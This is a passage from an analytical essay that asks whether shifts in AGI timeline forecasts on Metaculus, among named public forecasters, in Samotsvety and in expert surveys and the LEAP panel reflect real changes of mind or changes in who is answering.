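Even people who made only one prediction had some relevant knowledge. Correcting their overconfidence would have improved their score from 0.245 to 0.220, which is clearly better than the score for answering 50% every time.

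Practice doesn't explain much of the difference. People with over 100 predictions scored 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, although they may have chosen harder questions later. The difference probably exists because the regulars were already better when they started and many weaker forecasters soon left. If the same is true on Metaculus, the newcomers to worry about are those who forecast once and never return, though their forecasts soon lose weight.

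Overconfidence distorts the aggregate less when forecasters err in both directions. If newcomers mostly expect AGI early, their overconfidence pushes the aggregate further toward early dates. For example, newcomers might put 90% on AGI by 2035 and be as overconfident as PredictionBook users with two to four predictions. Correcting for that overconfidence would move their forecast 39% of the way to 50%, to about 74%. If newcomers had half the weight in the aggregate, their overconfidence alone would raise it by about 8 points.

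In the PredictionBook data, every group of users, including regulars, also overestimated how often events would happen on questions more than a year from resolution. A similar bias on Metaculus would make the forecast AGI date too early whether or not anyone new joined.

### Fresh information or an echo

Newcomers may improve the aggregate because they can use information that wasn't available to forecasters who have since stopped updating. For example, someone making a first forecast in 2023 could take account of ChatGPT, which had not been released when the 2021 forecasts were made.

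New forecasts helped more when the crowd's views had really changed, but routinely discarding old ones lost useful information. Across their 650 Metaculus questions, Hassoun and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.143 from the plain median of all forecasts. Giving more weight to forecasts made since the last probable break in the crowd's views improved the score to 0.137. Keeping only the newest fifth of forecasts brought no gain, and counting each forecast 10% less than the next newer one worsened the score to 0.151. The aggregates for the AGI questions also routinely give recent forecasts more weight, but the difference is much smaller, at about 1.2% per forecast.

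If newcomers gradually corrected an outdated crowd, the aggregate would tend to keep moving in the same direction from one day to the next. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On questions with few predictions, a rise one day made a fall the next day more likely, which suggests that individual forecasts had pushed the aggregate too far. Questions with the most predictions had slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, which disappeared after two days. These results give little sign that newcomers gradually make an outdated aggregate more accurate.

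Newcomers may also add nothing if they copy the aggregate, which they can see before they forecast. A *Mantic Monday* post on Metaculus's old scoring system explained that anyone spamming forecasts to collect points did best by entering the current community figure. Copying leaves the aggregate unchanged but makes forecasters seem to agree more than they do. On a date question, a newcomer who sets their median to the displayed date puts 50% before it, as the aggregate does, so the date can't move.

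Newcomers who copy the aggregate slow its response to news. On the strong question, 56 newcomers who all hold a new view would move the aggregate probability halfway to that view. If every second newcomer copied the aggregate instead, the probability would move only 29% of the way.

On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, forecasters choose the displayed median unusually often. But forecasts don't get closer together as more people join. The middle half of forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points with both 8 and 32 forecasters.

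The best experiment on copying used Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) hid other people's estimates from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast, then revealed the estimates and let the users revise. For 13 stocks in the pilot, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones in ten cases, less accurate in two and equally accurate in one. Seeing the consensus made individual forecasts more accurate, but it kept people's private information out of the average. Estimize began hiding the consensus in November 2015, and its accuracy improved over the following year.

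Metaculus now hides the community median at the start of tournament questions for a similar reason. This can't help with people who join an AGI question years after it opened. A newcomer who moves halfway towards the displayed date may well make a better forecast as a result, but the aggregate loses half of the difference between that person's original view and the community's.

### Who volunteers to forecast AI

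People also choose which questions to answer. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) argues that more "doomish" forecasters will be much keener to join a project that measures AI risk. Its author had the impression that most top forecasters did not expect AI to have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution soon. The forecasters who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, were far from typical of that group. Recruiting people with excellent records would not remove this selection effect if those who accept already expect AGI soon.

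The newsletter cites no survey to support this, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect should be stronger on Metaculus, where nobody invites a balanced sample of forecasters.

Still, people who expect fast progress can be right. Of the questions that 169 people answered in the XPT in 2022, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Language models did much better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

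Forecasters with good general records could have underestimated AI progress, and an influx of enthusiasts could have corrected the aggregate. If the old pool is 10 points too low and the newcomers are 10 points too high, weighting them equally removes the error. If the old pool is right and the newcomers are still 10 points too high, equal weighting makes the aggregate 5 points too high. Progress on test scores favours the view that the old pool was too low, but it doesn't settle when a system will meet all of an AGI question's criteria.

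### Forecasting without feedback

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions that resolved fairly quickly. The questions Hassoun and colleagues used were open for 145 days on average, and the crowd-size studies were limited to a year or less. Grilo could score Metaculus forecasts made five years before resolution on only eight questions. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.278 on them, worse than always answering 50%, but the sample is too small to conclude anything.

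Forecasters on short questions also find out when they were wrong. The strong AGI question has not resolved, so forecasters who joined it in 2020 have had no more feedback from its outcome than those who joined in 2025.

Forecasts can be partly scored on dates that have already passed, but these scores are a poor guide. In December 2024, the crowd on the weak question gave a 25% chance of AGI by September 2025. AGI didn't arrive, so that forecast scores 0.0625, while a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 (lower is better). The person who gave 2% would get the same score whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2060. Until AGI arrives, this scoring always favours later dates, so it would make almost any group of newcomers with early dates look like a distortion.

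A fairer test would compare newcomers and earlier forecasters on AI questions that resolve within a year or two, using only people who had also answered an AGI question. It would show which group had judged AI progress better so far. Applying the result to the AGI date would still require assuming that skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to ten or more.

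## Public forecasters followed by name, 2022 to 2026

Some people publish predicted dates for AGI under their own names and revise them publicly. Comparing each person's forecasts over time excludes the effect of newcomers and requires no Metaculus data.

### The FutureSearch chart

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of 13 named people from about 2023 to April 2026, with a short commentary. FutureSearch is a company that makes AI forecasting tools. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio is a leading AI scientist. The others write about AI and when it will reach various milestones: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic, Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra, Peter Wildeford, Benjamin Todd, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. The chart also includes FutureSearch's own forecast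 and the Metaculus community's.

FutureSearch included people who had given at least two specific dates for AGI, with some indication of uncertainty and a similar definition. The shared definition was AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch applied it loosely, including some forecasts for AI that outperforms the best programmers and others for the automation of 99% of remote work. Some people also changed their definition from one forecast to the next. The ranges around the medians are partly guesses, because people described their uncertainty in different ways.

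FutureSearch also rounded the dates when the forecasts were made to four points: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Forecasts from August 2025 and January 2026 therefore both appear as "late 2025".

Most of the 13 moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Besiroglu did not. Most who updated during 2025 moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Wildeford. Only Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The Metaculus community also moved its date later in 2025, but it shouldn't count as another forecaster here because its members may have changed.

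### Four individual paths

Kokotajlo and Lifland both work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their AGI medians up to January 2026. The last row, for April 2026, is based on a report by Kokotajlo and colleagues that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
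|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In early 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by a year and Lifland's moved earlier by a year. The chart can't show this because it has only one point for early 2025.

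The passing of time can't explain Kokotajlo's later dates. His median moved from 2027 to December 2030 in the 12 months to January 2026. Suppose his old curve put 15% on AGI arriving during 2025. Ruling out 2025 would move his median to the date where the old curve reached 57.5%. For that date to be December 2030, the old curve would have needed to put 35% between January 2026 and mid-2027 but only 7.5% in the following three and a half years, which would be very odd. He also said that an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him to move to 2028 in February 2025, probably helped by a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

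In August 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. He had thought very fast progress plausible that year, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, because the steady trend had become easier to trust, but he didn't think this outweighed the disappointing progress.

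Todd, the only person to move to an earlier date during 2025, later decided that his forecasts had still been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his forecasts, including those for the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September. So the majority who moved to later dates in 2025 probably moved in the wrong direction.

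### Revisions since April 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. An AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead published a first forecast of January 2029. Including it would have barely changed the group's average, because it is almost exactly halfway between the other two dates.

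The AI Futures Project also changed what it was forecasting. Since August, it has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the group had already assumed this, but anyone who hadn't could move their date earlier without changing their mind about the technology.

The next revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI better at AI research than any human team would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it during 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Both the August and November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown,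 so a change of definition can't explain the revision.

Others reacted to the same estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several new forecasts, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable doing so. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so people who think slow data collection in other fields will hold AI back have learned nothing new about that constraint.

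### Samotsvety's two forecasts

The forecasting team Samotsvety published AGI forecasts shortly before and after ChatGPT's release. In September 2022, the team gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by late 2042, and 73% by 2100 (Samotsvety 2022). The eleven participants' 20-year estimates ranged from 10% to 70%. In January 2023, the team gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety 2023). Interpolating linearly between each person's figures in the January post gives an average of about 52% for 2042, 20 points higher than in September.

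Most of the participants were the same. The September post thanks ten people for their forecasts, and Lifland, who wrote it, makes eleven. The January post thanks ten people for forecasting or joining the discussion. Eight names appear in both: Tolga Bilge, Greg Justice, Jared Leibowich, Lifland, Jonathan Mann, Nuño Sempere, Pablo Stafforini and Misha Yagudin. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov appear only in September, and Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur only in January. Only eight people submitted forecasts in January, and they are identified only by number, so between six and eight of those forecasts came from people who had also forecast in September.

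The two newcomers can't have had much effect. Even if they gave the two highest figures for 2042, the other six people averaged 49%.

The departures could have had a larger effect. If all three people who left had forecast 10% in September, the bottom of the range, the other eight would have averaged about 45%. The departures would then account for about 13 of the 20 points, and possibly more if some of the eight also skipped the January forecast. But nothing suggests that the three were the most sceptical, and Samotsvety described the two sets of forecasters as very similar.

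The bigger problem is that the question changed. In September, AGI meant AI with as profound an effect on the economy as cheap AI that could replace all human labour. In January, it meant AI that passes a demanding Turing test against a very knowledgeable human. An AI might pass the test years before it transforms the economy, so the forecasters could have given a higher probability without changing their minds. They attributed the rise to more time to think, less reliance on base rates, and experience with the newest AI systems. The method of averaging also changed, but this made little difference, since the geometric mean of odds, also given in the January post, produces almost the same results.

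### Comparison with the Metaculus date

These forecasters mostly moved in the same direction as the strong question. Samotsvety's median was 2041 in January 2023. Linear interpolation between its September figures would put its median that month in the late 2060s, so its expected wait for AGI had fallen by about half or more. On Metaculus, the wait roughly halved between October 2022 and the following spring.

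In 2025, the changes were also similar in size. Kokotajlo's wait grew by about 37% between February and November, Lifland's by about 55% between April and November, and the strong question's by 49% between February and October.

Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts about 18 months earlier. The forecast on the strong question moved nine or ten months earlier between October and March, while the forecast on the weak question moved later, probably because time had passed.

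This makes it more believable that people on Metaculus changed their minds, but it doesn't show how much of each move came from them. If the stayers on the strong question had lengthened their waits in 2025 by the same proportion as Kokotajlo, that would account for about three quarters of the increase in the published wait. If they had done the same as his colleague Lifland, that would account for more than the whole increase, and turnover would have had to move the date earlier.

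Metaculus and the named forecasters would also move in the same direction if turnover caused the moves, because after a year of disappointing AI progress newcomers also arrive with later dates than they would have given a year before. It would have been better evidence about turnover if Metaculus had moved sharply earlier while nearly every named forecaster moved later, since changed minds would be hard to credit for that. There are also only three periods to compare, and two unrelated series that each moved earlier or later at random would agree in all three one time in eight.

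### Who publishes an update

People are more likely to write about their AGI date when it has changed. This alone would exaggerate how often people change their minds, but it wouldn't bias the apparent direction of the changes. That bias arises if people who move their date earlier are more likely to publish than people who move it later, for instance because they find the news urgent. Suppose 10 forecasters move their dates earlier and 15 move them later. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second write about it, readers see six announcements of earlier dates and three of later ones, although most of the forecasters moved their dates later.

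FutureSearch found that everyone who updated in early 2026 moved to an earlier date, but this leaves out anyone who looked at the evidence that spring and kept the same date, because they had no change to announce. The many moves to later dates published in 2025 show that people announce changes in both directions, but not that they are equally likely to announce each kind.

A fixed schedule removes most of this bias, because forecasters then publish whether or not their views have moved. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it planned to update every quarter. In its August update, which was late, the group reported that its dates had hardly changed, a result few people would publish without a schedule. The November update is less representative because the group rushed it out in response to METR's estimate.

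The people on the chart also differ from typical Metaculus users. Lifland said in 2022 that he gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight because anyone could contribute. He guessed that fewer than 20% of contributors to those forecasts had done the equivalent of reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk of AI seeking power. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read it. People who follow the subject this closely may react sooner to technical evidence, such as the length of tasks AI can do, and less to a product like ChatGPT, whose underlying technology they already knew.

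### Forecasters who listen to one another

The named forecasters do not form their forecasts independently. Kokotajlo announced his date of late 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In August 2026 he also assumed slower growth in AI's usefulness for coding than the surveys suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he spent time around people with earlier dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion, so at least some of the people on the chart discuss one another's arguments before publication.

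Kokotajlo and Lifland have also forecast on Metaculus. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in 2020 Lifland gave 2041 as his median for weak AGI. Lifland also took part in both Samotsvety forecasts, so the Metaculus chart and the Samotsvety figures aren't fully separate evidence.

They don't simply copy each other, though. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together, even though the two work in the same small group. In the table, the gap narrowed from five years to three in early 2025 but was back to about four by April 2026.

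Someone who moves because a colleague persuaded them has still changed their mind. The trouble comes in generalising from 13 connected people to the roughly 1,800 on the strong question. If the revisions of any two of the 13 have a correlation of 0.5, their average is as uncertain a guide to other people's revisions as the average of

13 / (1 + 12 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent forecasters. And that assumes the 13 were a random sample to begin with.

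## Panels that ask the same people again

The 13 people on the FutureSearch chart decided for themselves when to publish. A survey avoids this problem if researchers choose whom to invite and later survey the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel of AI experts, LEAP, in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) identified only one earlier group of AI experts whom researchers had surveyed more than once.

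### What a second answer controls for

A matched panel removes the entry and exit terms of the decomposition, but not the effect of dropout. Suppose a share r of the original group answers again, and their average view changes by A. The others' average view changes by B, but nobody records it. The change in the whole original group is then

r · A + (1 − r) · B.

The panel measures only A, so the smaller r is, the more the unknown B matters. Researchers can check whether the people who returned were similar in age, education or first forecast to those who didn't, but this doesn't show whether the two groups later changed their forecasts in similar ways.

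NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from the University of Michigan, sorts dropout by whether it happens in locating people, contacting them, or getting them to take part. Losing an expert whose email address no longer works is probably less worrying than losing one who has grown tired of AI, since boredom may go with a changed view. People who refused the first invitation are a separate problem that follow-up doesn't correct.

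Being asked repeatedly can also change people's answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who forecasts AI every month may start reading more about it, or may remember their last answer and stay close to it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to ask a comparable new group the same question at the same time. Panel members' lives also change, as the survey firm SSRS points out in *Panels They Are a-Changin’*. An academic might take a job at an AI company and remain on the panel.

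People rarely give the same number twice, even if their view hasn't changed. Sarma and colleagues think that repeated surveys of one panel may help tell updating from noise, but this takes at least three rounds. If beliefs stay the same and each answer contains an independent random error with variance σ², the error in a person's second answer is added to the first change and subtracted from the second. The correlation between the two changes is then −σ² / (2σ²) = −½, whereas lasting revisions don't reverse themselves in this way.

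### The researchers of 2016, asked again in 2019

In 2016, 352 AI researchers answered a survey about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all of them again in late 2019. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave usable forecasts that could be matched to their earlier ones. The new survey asked these people the 2016 question again, word for word.

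| Group | 50% date for HLMI in 2016 | 50% date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |
| All 2016 respondents, then a fresh sample in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |

The 49 people who answered twice moved their date later by 14 years, even though the two full samples hardly differed.

Zhang and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The survey used two versions of the question. Some people gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and others gave the number of years until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. When tested separately, the first version showed a shift (p = 0.03) and the second showed none (p = 0.86). A real change of mind should have appeared in both. Both versions also count years from the present, so anyone who repeated their old answers after three years and four months moved their date later by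 the same amount, which can explain part of the shift without a change of mind.

Dropout is an even bigger problem. The 49 who returned were 14% of the original group. If we treat the dates as simple averages, the other 303 would have needed to move only a little over two years earlier to cancel out the 14-year shift. The people who returned had initially given a slightly later date than the whole group (2062 against 2058). A smaller share of them had first degrees from Asia (14%, against 29% of those who didn't reply), and researchers with Asian degrees tended to expect HLMI sooner. In a regression on all the demographic variables together, none significantly predicted who replied.

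Forecasts for shorter-term milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, also shifted differently in the two groups. The fresh sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The returning researchers showed no significant change overall, and one test suggested that their forecasts had moved later. This is weak evidence, because the panel had fewer than ten pairs of answers for each milestone, but it suggests that following the same people can show the opposite trend from comparing two different samples.

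### The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023

The best-known shift in expert opinion comes from two surveys with mostly different respondents. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. The aggregate date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), based on 461 answers, was 2060 after a small correction. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the same question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and got 2047 from 1,714 answers.

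The 2022 and 2023 surveys must have had few respondents in common. Even if everyone who replied in 2022 had replied again, they would have made up only 27% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023. At the 24% response rate that Zhang and colleagues achieved, they would have made up about 6%, and probably less, because the 2023 survey invited only people who had published in 2022.

AI Impacts also planned a matched panel. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them their old questions again. The results page reports no matched comparison, although it links to an anonymised dataset. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) describes respondents to the main survey as mostly new.

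The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Where they checked, this subset had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the extra venues don't seem to explain the fall. But the people who publish at those two conferences also change from year to year, and the check can't rule out an effect from that.

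Other results from the surveys make a composition effect look unlikely:

- How long people had worked in the field made no significant difference to their HLMI forecasts in 2023. If new researchers expect HLMI at about the same time as experienced ones, having more of them doesn't move the date.
- Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Even if their share had risen by 30 percentage points in a year, this would explain only about three of the 13 years.
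- The wait until HLMI fell by 12 years in both versions of the question, from 29 to 17 years when people gave years and from 46 to 34 when they gave probabilities. A different mix of the two versions can't have caused the fall.

These comparisons can't detect a change in who chose to reply. Only 17% replied in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2022 survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and Stein-Perlman knew of no good way to measure whether this affected who took part. The 2023 survey described its topic only vaguely in the invitations and offered $50, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Grace and colleagues looked for response bias and found none large enough to affect the results much.

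Most of the 13-year fall was therefore probably a real change of opinion among AI researchers, though no one has shown this for individual researchers. The forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. The 2023 date for automating all occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for automating all tasks. The date for occupations had also fallen, by 48 years since 2022.

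### Who is on LEAP

LEAP is the first continuous panel of AI experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents it as a three-year survey. The institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and drew up lists in four fields:

| Field | How the institute found people | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Top-cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8% |
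| Economics | Top-cited authors on AI and technology, an expert panel, conference attendees | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | Research staff at institutions that lead the AI policy debate | 881 | 96 | 11% |

These lists supplied 280 of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the others presumably came through recommendations, since invited experts suggested 172 more people. The institute also invited 67 superforecasters and about 2,600 members of the public, whom it chose from diligent participants in its earlier studies.

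Because of the low response rate, the panel differs from the people on the lists. According to Murphy and colleagues, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute weights the answers to correct for this, which hardly changed the results, but weighting works only if the lab employees who replied think like those who didn't.

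The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays participants and rewards accuracy on questions that resolve. By June 2026 it had completed nine waves, on subjects including science, the economy, robotics and security. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, which gives a useful baseline for measuring dropout.

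### Wave 1 against wave 8

The institute first repeated a wave 1 question in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question is about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on the statistician Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person gives a probability for each level, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

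Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who completed both waves, among them 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Matched participants | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters, mean expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public, mean expected level | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
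| Experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely | 38% | 53% | +15 points |

Of all matched participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one. If these percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 195 people stayed within a point, 40 rose and 29 fell.

The 74% who stayed within one point can include people whose views changed a lot, because one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Someone who went from being certain that AI would be a technology of the decade to being certain that it would be one of the century would still be counted among them.

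The 15% and 11% did not necessarily change their minds either. If changes follow a bell curve and 26% of people moved by more than a point, the standard deviation of the changes is about 0.9. Random error of about 0.6 of a point in each answer would produce that even if nobody's view changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split of 40 people rising and 29 falling would also be unsurprising.

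The evidence for a rise in the averages is stronger. At least 197 of the 264 must have been experts, since the institute had invited only 67 superforecasters. With that many people and a standard deviation of 0.9, the average change has a standard error of about 0.06, so the experts' rise of 0.20 is about three times what chance would typically produce. Much of the rise seems to have come from small moves. If the large moves averaged one and a half levels in each direction, together they would have raised the average by only about 0.06.

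The jump from 38% to 53% looks more dramatic because it counts only the level each person thought most likely. An expert who went from 35% to 34% on "decade" and from 34% to 35% on "century" would count as having switched. Some people may also have come down to "century" from a higher level. In spring 2026, the average expert gave "century" only a 35% chance.

The institute's post doesn't give the dropout rate. If wave 1 had about as many experts and superforecasters as wave 2, the 264 were 79% of them. If all 339 experts and 67 invited superforecasters answered wave 1, the 264 were 65%. To cancel out the rise, those who dropped out would have had to lower their expected level by between 0.4 and 0.8 on average while everyone else raised theirs. That seems unlikely, so dropout is a much smaller problem for this result than for the 2019 one.

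Repeated asking is harder to rule out as a cause. Before wave 8, a regular panellist had answered up to seven surveys and spent hours on their forecasts. The public panel, whose members also took repeated surveys, provides a partial check. Their average forecast barely rose, so answering repeated questions about AI doesn't automatically raise people's forecasts, though it could still affect experts differently.

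### One AGI date, asked once

A panellist who raises their estimate of AI's impact in 2040 doesn't necessarily expect AGI sooner. They could be responding to how quickly businesses are adopting AI.

Wave 8 included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement before 2039. Once the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 is included, someone who gave all the median answers would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057.

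The date is for when panellists agree, which could be some time after AGI itself arrives. It also depends on who is on the panel by then. The institute had already revised its launch post after the forum user titotal criticised how it presented another question about what panellists would say.

The institute doesn't appear to have asked for an AGI date in any earlier wave. Wave 1 asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and wave 8 asked when rapid progress would arrive, but these are different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises wave 9, which was about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and the highlights include no new AGI date. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits next.

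### Using panels in place of Metaculus records

For the months after ChatGPT, the researcher surveys are a fairly good substitute. They cover most of the period when the Metaculus dates fell, and people couldn't join them just because they had read an article about AGI. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' expected wait for HLMI shrank by about 35%. If the Metaculus forecasters of October 2022 had, by the following April, shortened their expected waits by the same percentage, their median on the strong question would have moved from 2039 to late 2033, which is roughly 70% of the actual fall to October 2031. The estimate assumes that Metaculus users react to news as AI researchers do, and the second researcher survey came six months after that April.

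LEAP helps less with the moves of 2025 and 2026, partly because its repeated question has no arrival date and partly because of when it was asked. The median date on Metaculus's strong question moved later by almost a year between August and October 2025, then most of the way back by March 2026. LEAP asked its question near the beginning and the end of that period, so it would have missed a change of mind in the autumn that people had reversed by spring.

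A survey of Metaculus's own forecasters would fill the gap better. Researchers could draw a random sample of everyone who has forecast on the strong question, including people who have since stopped, and ask them for the chance of AGI before a fixed date. They could then ask the same people again after the next large move. If people's answers changed with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 200 people who answered both times would be enough to measure the average change to within about three points. That would be precise enough to detect a fall the size of the 11 points in 2025 that the passing of time doesn't explain.
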